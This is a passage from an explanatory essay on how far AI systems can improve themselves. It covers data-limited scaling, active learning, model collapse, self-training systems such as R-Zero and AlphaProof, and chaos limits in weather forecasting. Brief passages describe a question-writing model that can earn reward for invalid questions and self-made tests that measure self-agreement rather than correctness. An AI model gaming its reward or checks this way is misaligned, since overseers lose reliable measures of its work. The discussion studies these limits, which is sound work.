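| Kim and colleagues, average of five | 200 million tokens | 3.8 |
| Kim and colleagues, extrapolated limit | 200 million tokens | 5.2 |
| Q Labs, March 2026 | 100 million tokens | 10 |
| Mandal and colleagues, 256 passes | 100 million tokens | 12 |
| Mandal and colleagues, 960 passes | 100 million tokens | 12.9 |

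The first three rows use a different reference method from the last three, so the table does not show that efficiency more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. Q Labs also developed the method behind the last two rows and tested it on its own benchmark. Those two rows share a reference, and they show diminishing returns, since going from 256 to 960 passes lowered the loss by only 0.016 nats.

With earlier methods, using more computing power to train on a fixed text made predictions worse beyond a certain point. Developers had kept the same training settings at every scale, although larger models and more passes over the text require a stronger penalty to prevent memorization. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) set out to fix this in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. They searched for the best settings in 110 combinations of model size, text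 and passes, and fitted formulas to the results. They then used the formulas to choose settings for runs up to 12 times larger than any they had searched.

On 100 million tokens, the older approach reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at about 10^19 arithmetic operations. The new settings with averaging reached 3.27 with the same computing power and just under 3.20 with ten times as much. With the new settings alone, the loss eventually started to rise again. With averaging, the best size for each model and the best number of passes nearly stopped growing, and almost all the extra computing power went into training more models.

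Saving text this way takes a lot of computation. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, averaging even two models trained on 100 million tokens is worthwhile only above roughly 2 × 10^19 operations, about 7,000 times what one training pass over that text takes with a model of the size Hoffmann and colleagues would recommend.

### Whether the gains survive at larger scale

All these experiments used tiny amounts of text by current standards. Kim and colleagues repeated theirs with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains. Their fitted curves suggest that the advantage would stay constant with even more text.

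Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found a less encouraging pattern. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and estimated how much fresh text each repeated token was worth. They replaced D in the scaling law with

D + η × D′

where D is the fresh text, D′ is the repeated text, and η is the value of a repeated token compared with a fresh one. The value of η starts near 1 and falls with each pass, so the total approaches a ceiling. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier work had found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text and that the benefit then fades quickly. Qin and colleagues found that the ceiling also depends on the size of the model and on how much text it has per parameter.

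At 20 tokens per parameter, their fit gives a ceiling of about 15 times the original text for a model with 30 million parameters, and about 5 times for one with 600 million. Extending the formula to Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters gives only about 1.6 times. That last figure is a long extrapolation, since Chinchilla is more than 100 times larger than any model they trained, and the fitted exponents are uncertain.

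The two findings do not quite contradict each other, because Qin and colleagues held each model's size fixed and did not average several models, the source of much of Kim and colleagues' gain. But if repetition loses its value in large models, a tenfold gain on 100 million tokens is weak evidence of what a developer could get from trillions.

Developers can also get more from existing text by choosing which parts to use. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an undated essay on the writer Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment that combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At the largest computing budget, replacing the oldest text collection with the newest cut the computing power needed for the same benchmark performance by a factor of 12, while replacing the oldest model design with the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newer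 collections are much larger and use better filters, including classifiers that learn which text improves a model.

An AI could automate much of this work by training small models on different selections and comparing the results. However, the experiment used small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. The essay suggests that selection may matter less for large ones. It also notes that most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, so better selection can only draw on a finite amount of text.

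### How much human text is left

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human-written text at roughly 300 trillion tokens and expected training sets to match it between 2026 and 2032. Researchers still use this estimate, and Baron and colleagues cite the early end of the date range. The estimate leaves out private messages, video and measurements from instruments. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can check how close their training sets are to that size, because the laboratories do not publish full accounts of their training data.

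Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computing power developers use for the first stage of training grows fourfold each year. A developer who increases model size and training text in proportion needs roughly twice as much text whenever computing power quadruples. If both trends continued, the need for text would double every year while the supply barely changed. Even if a tenfold gain in data efficiency held at full scale, it would offset only three to four years of that growth.

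Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a data shortage fairly smoothly by training systems on data the systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. Existing text is also limited because it contains only what people have observed, inferred or imagined. If nobody has made the measurement that would distinguish two theories, an AI cannot settle the question by reading more text.

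### Choosing what to observe

A system that can choose its observations may need far fewer of them. Suppose a ceramic cracks above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer has many identical samples. The engineer would need about 1,000 tests at random temperatures to find the threshold to within a degree or so. The engineer could instead test the first sample at 500 degrees. If it cracks, the threshold is lower, so the next test is at 250. Each test halves the remaining range, and ten tests are enough because 2^10 is 1,024.

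This is the simplest case of active learning, in which the learner decides which data to collect. The saving grows with the precision required. Finding the threshold to within a thousandth of a degree would take about a million random tests but only 20 chosen ones. Each chosen test gives one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. But after 500 random tests, the remaining range is only about 4 degrees wide, so the next random test has a 0.4 per cent chance of narrowing it.

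Halving the range works only if the engineer waits for each result before choosing the next temperature. With more furnaces, the engineer can run several evenly spaced tests at once and finish in fewer rounds:

| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

If every test takes a month, the plan that uses the fewest samples takes ten months and the fastest plan takes one. A system should therefore choose the first plan if it is short of samples and the second if it is short of time.

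The exponential saving depends on the engineer being able to tell from each result whether to go higher or lower next. Suppose the ceramic has some useful property only within a single one-degree band. Every test outside the band gives the same negative result, so the engineer can't tell which way to go. On average they would need about 500 tests to find the band, however cleverly they chose the temperatures.

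Noise can also remove the advantage. If 10 per cent of tests give the wrong answer, the engineer can repeat each test five times and take the majority result. This takes 50 tests and finds the right range about 92 per cent of the time. But if samples near the threshold crack almost at random, 51 per cent of the time on one side and 49 per cent on the other, a single reliable comparison takes more than 13,000 tests.

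Chosen data can also mislead when the learner's assumptions are wrong. If the ceramic cracks in two separate temperature ranges, repeatedly halving the search range may find the edge of one and miss the other, whereas random tests would probably hit both. In many fields, researchers can't choose which data to collect. Astronomers who wanted to measure how the Sun bends starlight had to wait for a total eclipse, and economists cannot run the same recession twice with different interest rates.

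In 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that searched for better mixtures for producing hydrogen from water using light. The search involved ten variables, and testing every combination of just five settings for each would have taken nearly 10 million experiments. The robot ran 688 in eight days, with a program using the results so far to choose each new batch, and found mixtures about six times as active as the ones it started with. This is strong evidence that experiments chosen this way can replace a huge number of unchosen ones, but it doesn't show that the robot found the best mixture, since nobody tested the millions of other combinations.

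### Waiting for the world

The Liverpool robot saved time by working almost continuously and choosing its experiments well, but it didn't make the reactions any faster. Many other processes also set a minimum time for research. Even fast-growing bacteria need about 20 minutes to divide, a new generation of mice takes two or three months, and a trial to find out whether patients are still healthy after five years takes at least five years.

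Researchers can sometimes get results sooner by paying for a larger trial. Suppose a drug reduces the yearly risk of a heart attack from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. A trial with a standard 80 per cent chance of detecting this needs about 2,200 people in each group if it lasts five years, or about 10,800, roughly five times as many, if it lasts one. But extra patients do not help if the drug's effect, or its harm, takes five years to appear.

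Instruments also take time to build. Einstein predicted gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, in 1916. Construction of the LIGO detectors in the United States began in 1994. They ran for years without detecting a wave, and first recorded one in 2015 after a major upgrade. A much better physicist might have proposed the design decades earlier and avoided some of the mistakes, but building the four-kilometre vacuum tubes would still have taken time.

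Suppose finding the ceramic's threshold takes ten rounds, each with three weeks of analysis and one week in the furnace, or 40 weeks in total. A system that does the analysis instantly finishes in ten weeks, only four times as fast. If it also runs nine tests at once, it needs three rounds and finishes in three weeks. With 999 furnaces, it finishes in one week. Better reasoning can't shorten that further unless the system finds a different kind of test, such as a simulation that predicts the threshold, which would be possible only if it already knew enough about the material.

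Robots cannot test changes to themselves as easily as software can. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, compares robots that improve themselves with coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. A coding agent can test many versions of itself at once and restore an old version if a change goes wrong. A robot needs time for every attempt, often needs a person to put the objects back, and wears out its gripper as it practises. If it breaks an object, restoring its old software does not undo the damage.

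In an early experiment that Luo and colleagues cite, from 2016, Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta had a robot teach itself to grasp objects through about 50,000 attempts, which took 700 hours, or 50 seconds per attempt. At that rate, a million attempts would take one robot about 19 months of continuous operation. A hundred robots could do it in less than six days, but somebody would have to buy and maintain them, and their grippers and sensors would not all behave alike.

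The results of physical tests can also be harder to judge. Luo and colleagues warn that an automatic check on whether a grasp succeeded can miss whatever its sensors do not detect, and that the robot may then learn the mistake. Automated chemistry has had a similar problem. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data, which took months, and argued that the laboratory had misidentified many of its products and had not made any new materials.

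Luo and colleagues found physical systems that improve their behaviour, and some that improve their own learning procedures. None of the physical studies they reviewed isolated a gain from recursion itself. They also cite evidence that when robots collect more data on their own, the gains are often modest, level off and sometimes reverse. This may be partly because a robot left to practise can spend its time on grasps it already makes well, and it learns very little from repeating them.

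## Training on data the system makes itself

A language model can write new training text far more easily than a robot can practise grasping, so developers could try to make up for a shortage of human text by training models on their own output. Whether this improves a model's predictions depends on what the output contains that the model was not already using.

### What processing cannot add

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether it rained yesterday in a village with no rain gauge. It rains there on half of all days, and the reading from a gauge in the next village matches this village's weather four days out of five. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. Knowing for certain whether it rained would provide 1 bit, and the neighbouring gauge provides 0.28 bits. If the forecaster wrote a thousand essays about the village's weather from that one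 reading and trained a new model on them, the essays together would still contain at most 0.28 bits about yesterday's rain.

This limit is the data processing inequality:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

M is the unknown fact, D is all the evidence the system has, Y is whatever it produces from D, and I is mutual information. Zenil (2026) notes in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* that the inequality still holds if the system uses random numbers, as long as they have no connection of their own to M. A second gauge would help because its reading would add to D.

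The inequality does not determine how much of the information in D a system already uses. A forecaster that has ignored the neighbouring gauge could improve a lot without new data.

Training on one's own text does not automatically bring such an improvement. If a new model R learns to predict text written by an old model Q, its expected log loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The new model cannot change H(Q), the entropy of the old model's text. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss due to differences between the two models, and it is zero only when they give the same probabilities. The new model therefore minimizes its loss on Q's text by matching Q exactly, including Q's mistakes.

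### A coin re-estimated from its own tosses

With a finite amount of text the copy is not exact, and the errors build up. Suppose a model estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from 100 real tosses. It then simulates 100 tosses using its estimate, makes a new estimate from those alone, and so on. The estimates are right on average in every generation, but they spread further and further from 0.5. Zenil gives a formula for this kind of resampling, in which each generation removes on average 1/N of the remaining diversity, where N is the number of tosses. For a coin, the diversity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance of heads. It follows that the standard deviation of the estimate after t generations of 100 tosses is

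0.5 × √(1 − 0.99^t)

After 100 generations this is about 0.4, and it can never exceed 0.5. By the 100th generation, about 45 per cent of such models would have reached an estimate of exactly 0 or 1. They would stay there, because all their simulated tosses would come out the same. The first real toss to land the other way would then give them an infinite log loss.

The table compares this procedure with two others. In one, 10 of the 100 tosses in each later generation are real. In the other, the model keeps its 100 original tosses and adds all the simulated ones.

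| Generation | Latest simulated tosses only | 10 real and 90 simulated | All tosses so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.106 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 0.398 | 0.112 | 0.064 |
| Without limit | 0.500 | 0.112 | 0.064 |

Keeping all the tosses prevents most of the damage, but the estimate never improves on the one from the original 100 tosses. The mixed procedure wastes its fresh data. By generation 100 it has used 1,090 real tosses, and an estimate from all 1,090 real tosses alone would have had a standard deviation of 0.015.

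### Model collapse

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar decline in language models, which they called model collapse. They trained each model on text generated by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations wrote increasingly repetitive nonsense. When they kept a random tenth of the original human text in each round, quality fell only slightly.

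Making a tenth of each generation's data fresh is not always enough. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that with this share, the output of diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, still drifted away from the real distribution. The coin example also includes only the first of the three sources of error that *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists as building up over the generations: finite samples, limits on what the network can represent, and imperfect training. According to the review, collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data.

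Outside that extreme case, the result depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains and how the training set grows, according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026). Replacing old data can have very different effects from adding to it, although adding prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies require developers to control the training loop, know which model wrote the text, or have labels for it. A developer who collects pages from the web may not be able to do any of these.

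Researchers also define collapse in different ways. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) defines collapse as worse performance on test data the model did not train on. The error of the model that keeps all its tosses rises only slightly, from 0.050 to 0.064. But the model has collapsed under the first definition, because it has 10,000 tosses by generation 100, and 10,000 real tosses would have given an error of 0.005.

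This difference helps explain some of the more alarming claims. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result that even a tiny share of synthetic data can trigger collapse, but collapse there means that enlarging the training set stops helping. A stable model could still have this problem, which is serious for self-improvement because the system needs to get better, not just avoid getting worse.

### Why self-training can still work

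Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40 per cent of the time and spreads its other answers across many wrong ones. If it answers 100 times and takes the most common answer, it will almost certainly be right. Its developers can then train it to give that answer on the first attempt. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model learns to give more reliably the answers it already rates best. The model no longer needs 100 attempts, but the training gives it no new information about the world.

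Sharpening can raise accuracy only up to a limit, and it can make predictions worse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its most probable answer is right and has a probability of 40 per cent. On the other 40, its most probable answer is wrong, and the right answer has a probability of only 10 per cent. With one attempt at each question, the model gets 28 right on average. If sharpening raises the probability of every top answer to 99 per cent, the model gets nearly 60 right, and more sharpening can't take it past 60. But its average log loss, the measure that matters for predictive power, rises from 1.47 nats to at least 1.85, because it now gives the right answer a probability of 1 per cent or less on 40 of the questions.

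A system can improve further when checking an answer is easier than finding one, a difference researchers call the generation–verification gap. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 1 per cent of its attempts. A vote among its answers would fail, but with a perfect checker, the model would have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one correct solution to learn from in 300 attempts.

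The checker has to be very reliable. If it accepts 5 per cent of bad solutions to the same problem, only about one in six accepted solutions is right, and the model trains mostly on mistakes. Models have a poor record of checking their own work. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. They also describe a study in which nine models revised drafts of literary translations, improving fluency and style much more consistently than faithfulness to the original.

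An independent verifier supplies information that the model lacks. A yes-or-no verdict provides a full bit of information only when the model assigns equal probability to both results. If the model correctly assigns a 99% probability to failure, a verdict provides 0.08 bits on average. A self-training system therefore learns little from problems it nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

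Two systems from 2025 use this idea to invent their own exercises. In the first, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model sets itself programming tasks and solves them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code to find the true output and check the answer.

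The model earns a reward for each correct solution. It also earns a reward for proposing a task. This second reward is higher when the model solves the task less often, but zero if it never solves it, which favours tasks that are hard but possible. The only example the model received at the start was a program that returns its input unchanged.

After this training, a coding model with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.4 on standard coding and mathematics tests, up from 40.2. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. The mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training exercises were in code. Larger models gained more. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2.

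"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The models had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and some of the gain may come from drawing out abilities they already had. The same method added only 3.2 points to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which belongs to a different model family, while training on human-written problems added 4.5 points.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did without the Python check as well in *R-Zero*. They trained two copies of one model in turn, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer is treated as correct. A question goes into the Solver's training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match that answer. The Challenger gets the most reward when about half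 of the answers match, and it loses reward for writing repetitive questions.

A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 42.6 to 49.1 on mathematics tests in three rounds. The same model scored 49.0 when trained on problems with human-supplied answers. But its score fell to 46.5 in the fourth round, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters had already peaked in the first. Huang and colleagues compared the official answers, which were chosen by the Solver's vote, with those of GPT-4o, a stronger model that they treated as always right. The share that agreed fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third. As the questions got harder, the Solver's vote became less reliable.

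A question with no right answer can also produce disagreement, so the Challenger may earn a reward for writing one. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) measures how many of the questions are valid and trains the Solver on repaired versions.

Huang and colleagues found that Absolute Zero, despite its outside check, did not do better than R-Zero, raising the same 4-billion-parameter model only to 46.4 on the mathematics tests. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because R-Zero practised mathematics and Absolute Zero practised code.

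Researchers have since extended the approach to games and software agents, as *LongZero* (2026) describes. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies it to models that answer questions by searching for information. The system needs no human-written training questions, but the documents it finds can contain facts the model has never seen, so every search can add to D in the data processing inequality.

### Proofs that a computer can check

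Formal mathematics provides the strongest evidence for self-training because proof checking stays reliable as problems get harder. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program checks every step against fixed rules. A system can attempt theorems far beyond its usual ability, and the checker will still identify which of its proofs are correct.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned in this way. A language model translated mathematics problems into millions of formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, learning from each proof that Lean accepted. Translation mistakes did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still learn from a correct proof of the wrong statement. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. People translated the contest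 problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem. While working on the hardest ones, it also generated variations and trained on them. In 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six Olympiad problems with proofs that Lean checked.

This is a substantial improvement from training on problems that the system largely creates and checks itself. However, Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, or whether a theorem is worth proving. The axioms already determine which proofs are valid, so a prover that improves this way learns more of the axioms' consequences but nothing new about the physical world.

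### Zenil's case against closed self-training

Zenil originally claimed to prove that models trained on their own output could not bring about an intelligence explosion. The argument had three steps:

1. Let α be the share of each generation's training signal that comes from outside the model, whether from new data, experiments or a verifier.
2. An intelligence explosion requires a system that needs less and less outside help, so α must shrink towards zero.
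3. When α shrinks towards zero, a model that learns by imitating its training data collapses.

A later version of the paper shows that the third step does not always hold. Suppose there is no sampling error, and α is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The difference between the model and the outside data still shrinks towards zero, and only 1 per cent of it is left after 99 generations. If α shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the difference remains forever. The result depends on the total outside influence over all the generations. To overcome sampling error as well, Zenil lets the number of outside examples grow while their share falls. For example, one generation might have 10 outside examples among 100, and a much later one 100 among 10,000.

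The second step has a different problem, because a system can need less help from people without needing less information from the world. A laboratory run entirely by AI systems would have no human input, but its instruments would supply new measurements every day. The later version makes much the same distinction, and also treats self-play in chess and machine-checked proof as open loops, since the rules determine the result whatever the model predicts.

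Imitation alone gives a system no direction for improvement, so it needs another way to tell which changes are better. A fixed check can do this for chess or code. Zenil argues that an intelligence explosion would also require progress in areas where no fixed check exists. The system would then have to improve its own tests, and those tests could end up measuring whether it agrees with itself instead of whether it is right. R-Zero's falling label accuracy is a small example of this.

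The best reply is that self-training systems usually select from their output instead of imitating all of it, and selection does not always need outside information. A model can take a majority vote among its answers, or search further ahead as AlphaZero did in chess, and then train on the results. By Zenil's own equations, a model trained on selected examples moves towards those examples and away from its earlier behaviour. Such a system can keep improving until it has worked out everything useful that follows from its data and rules, and neither his argument nor the data processing inequality can be used to estimate how far off that point is.

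Testing is less of a problem for prediction than Zenil suggests, because log loss can score both weak and very strong forecasters as long as real outcomes are available.

### What can be computed and what must be observed

Zenil illustrates the role of computation with a list that contains a single 1 among zeros. If the list has 1,024 entries, finding the position of the 1 provides 10 bits of information. A system with time to read only half of the entries gains 5.5 bits on average, while a faster system that reads all of them gains the full 10. The extra speed adds nothing to the list, so this is consistent with the data processing inequality. Epiplexity, a measure of usable structure proposed by Finzi and colleagues, similarly depends on available computation.

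Astronomers made both kinds of discovery in 1846. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet must be to cause small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Observers in Berlin then found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. The old records of Uranus had contained enough information to locate Neptune by calculation. Seventeen days later, William Lassell discovered Neptune's largest moon, Triton, with his telescope. Triton's separate effect on Uranus is far too small to show up in those records, so further calculation could not have revealed it.

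## Noise, chaos and other limits in the physical world

Le Verrier could find Neptune by calculation because planets move regularly. Many other things are much harder to predict, and even a system that reasoned perfectly could forecast them badly for three reasons. The outcome may be random, it may depend on details too small to measure, or working it out may require going through every step of the process, which can take too long. Better instruments help with unmeasured details and faster computers with long calculations, but neither helps with true randomness.

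Radioactive decay is the standard example of randomness. An atom has an even chance of decaying within one half-life, and according to quantum theory, no measurement can show in advance whether it will. No forecaster can therefore expect an average log loss below 0.693 nats on that question. Some physicists prefer versions in which hidden details determine the outcome, but nobody can learn those details well enough to predict it, so the limit is the same.

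Large numbers of radioactive atoms are far more predictable than single ones. Of 10^20 atoms, half will decay within one half-life, give or take about one part in 10^10. Where small uncertainties average out like this, randomness in atoms hardly affects forecasts of anything larger, but in some systems small uncertainties grow.

### What better measurement buys

In a chaotic system, the gap between two nearly identical starting states grows exponentially until they have little in common. A forecaster who knows the exact laws but measures the starting state with a small error will eventually make a large one. The predictability horizon is the time this takes:

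T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Here λ is the rate at which errors grow. If they double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or 0.347 per day. Suppose a forecaster measures temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that size after doubling five times, so the horizon is ten days. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds (ln 10)/0.347, or about 6.6 days, to the horizon. A forecast for 60 days ahead would require measuring temperature to within about three billionths of a degree.

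The prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even exponential progress in precision extends it only at a steady pace. A system that doubled its precision every year would gain two days of horizon a year.

Errors grow at very different rates in different systems. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every 10 million years, so measuring the Earth's position ten times more precisely extends the forecast by 10 million years. Past the forecast horizon, a forecaster can still use long-run averages, such as how often it rains in April.

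Judd and Smith (2001) point out that a perfect model and exact knowledge of the present state would give perfect forecasts for all time. In theory, enough noise-free readings of a single quantity would usually reveal the whole state, but noisy readings leave many states possible. Lorenz (1975) concluded that if observations cannot identify the true starting state, nobody has a basis for saying which later state will follow.

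### Lorenz's argument for a finite horizon

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there may be a limit to how far ahead forecasters can predict the atmosphere, however precisely they measure it. The formula implies no such limit, because it lets any forecast be extended by measuring more precisely. Air moves in patterns of many sizes, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Errors in small patterns grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to the larger patterns. Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest patterns they measure, they therefore extend the forecast by less than the previous halving did.

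How much less depends on how the wind's energy is spread across patterns of different sizes. Meteorologists describe this with the wavenumber, which is higher for smaller patterns. If energy falls as the wavenumber to the power −5/3, a standard estimate from turbulence theory is that an error spreads to patterns twice as large in a time proportional to their size to the power 2/3. Each step then takes only 63 per cent as long as the next step up. If the last step takes five days, the total is

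5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ...) = 13.5 days

even if the error starts in an infinitely small pattern. If energy falls as the wavenumber to the power −3, every step takes equally long and there is no limit. The table assumes that the largest patterns are 5,000 kilometres across.

| Smallest pattern measured | Horizon with −5/3 | Horizon with −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 km | 5.0 days | 5 days |
| 625 km | 10.1 days | 15 days |
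| 156 km | 12.2 days | 25 days |
| 5 km | 13.4 days | 50 days |
| 5 m | 13.5 days | 100 days |
| Without limit | 13.5 days | Without limit |

In the middle column, replacing a network that detects patterns of 5 kilometres with one that detects patterns of 5 metres gains about three hours.

According to Leung, in *Finite or infinite predictability horizon?*, Lorenz calculated the error growth for powers of −5/3 and −7/3 but only extrapolated to the infinite horizon at −3. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion* explains that the main objection to his model is that he combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with a −5/3 spectrum, which does not suit such flow at the scale of large weather systems. In the atmosphere, the power is about −3 for large patterns and about −5/3 for those below roughly 400 kilometres. The large patterns then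 add several slow steps, which would lengthen the horizon, but it would remain finite because the steps below 400 kilometres still sum to a finite time.

Detailed simulations support a limit of this kind, at roughly two to three weeks depending on the region and the method. This is strong evidence but not proof about the real atmosphere, because the simulations also simplify the smallest motions.

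Forecasters have not reached that limit yet. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) puts the doubling time of today's fairly large errors at about one day. It cites an estimate that the fast growth of small errors would become the main problem only if starting errors fell to about 10 per cent of their present size. Until then, the simple formula applies, and a tenfold reduction in starting errors would add 3.3 days to the forecast range. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in large patterns often limit even forecasts of fairly small ones.

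### Where the gains in weather forecasting came from

Weather forecasting is a good test of these ideas because forecasters can check every prediction within days. Bauer and colleagues (2015) found that forecast skill three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. If errors double daily, a forecaster could gain that extra day by halving the starting error.

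Bauer and colleagues credit scientific research, supercomputers, satellites and other observations. Their contributions are hard to separate because they depended on each other. For example, a satellite measures radiation, and forecasters need a good model and a lot of computing to turn its readings into temperatures at different heights.

Machine-learning models make it easier to separate the causes of better forecasts. Pangu-Weather, which the Chinese company Huawei released in 2023, learned from 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Pangu-Weather contains no physics equations, yet its forecasts were slightly better on standard measures than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. This improvement came from better use of existing records, since it required no new observing system.

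*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compared the computing time and accuracy of Pangu-Weather, an AI model, and ICON, a physics-based model, on forecasts starting from the same day in June 2021. A set of Pangu-Weather runs took 16 core hours. ICON took 2,900 core hours with a 20-kilometre grid and 1.3 million with a 2.5-kilometre grid. After three days, the error in high-altitude wind was between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second in every case, so the extra computing power made almost no difference to accuracy for this one forecast.

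That comparison leaves out the computing needed for training and the work of producing ERA5, which combines decades of observations with a physics-based model. Pangu-Weather can forecast with little computing partly because other people had already made the measurements and run the simulations.

Its success also showed that an old estimate of the data required did not apply to neural networks. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation that forecasting from past data alone would need about 10^30 years of records. The calculation assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and see what followed. Neural networks instead learn rules that carry over to new situations, and about 40 years of records were enough. People had taken the estimate as a reason to doubt all forecasting from past data alone,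 though it applied only to the search for a matching day.

By 2026, machine-learning weather models were beating the best physics-based ones on many common measures for forecasts up to ten days ahead, and weather services had begun to use them routinely. *AICON* (2026) describes one such operational model. Newer systems such as ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and Google DeepMind's GenCast produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. However, Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that machine-learning models still struggle with extremes unlike anything in their training data, and cite evidence that physics-based models predict record-breaking events better.

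### A month of skill in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit directly. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, and asked whether better starting conditions could have produced much better forecasts. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a forecast from the ERA5 estimate of the weather at the start.
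2. Compare it with what ERA5 shows for the following days.
3. Trace the error back through the network to find which small changes in the starting conditions would reduce it, and make them.
4. Repeat this many times, gradually extending the forecast.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The changes were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the weather, but they reduced the squared error at ten days by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In a more precise set of 61 forecasts, the error at 15 days was about the same as the original error at five. Useful skill, defined as a correlation of at least 0.6 between forecast and actual departures from normal air-pressure patterns, lasted 27.5 days. Pangu-Weather falls to that level after about nine days.

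Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. But Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors ruined all forecasts within two weeks, no forecast should track the real atmosphere for a month, whatever its starting state. They suggest that errors in small patterns may have only a weak effect on large patterns.

Chaos itself could also explain the result. Suppose errors double every two days, and a disturbance missing from the model pushes a storm 100 kilometres east on day 10. Moving the storm 3 kilometres west at the start would shift it 100 kilometres west by day 10, cancelling the disturbance. An optimizer with hindsight and millions of starting values to adjust can make many such corrections in advance. A forecaster working in real time doesn't know about the disturbance. The experiment therefore shows that GraphCast can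 follow the real weather for weeks with the right changes to its starting values, but not that the information needed to choose those changes existed on day 0.

A test with a second model supports this caution. When Vonich and Hakim gave the improved starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the average reduction in its error peaked at 21 per cent on day 4, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast that day. Some of this difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the improved data. But some of the changes to the starting conditions had probably corrected GraphCast's own faults rather than errors in the weather data.

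In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast's weights for each forecast instead of the starting conditions, and found that this improved the forecasts by a similar amount. Improving a forecast in hindsight is therefore not enough to tell whether the model or the data was at fault. They then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if Pangu-Weather's forecast improved too. This narrowed the gap between the two models' error reductions from 64 to 10 per cent. Requiring different models to agree may therefore help find real errors in the data, although two models trained on the same records can also share a mistake.

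### Models that miss the fast errors

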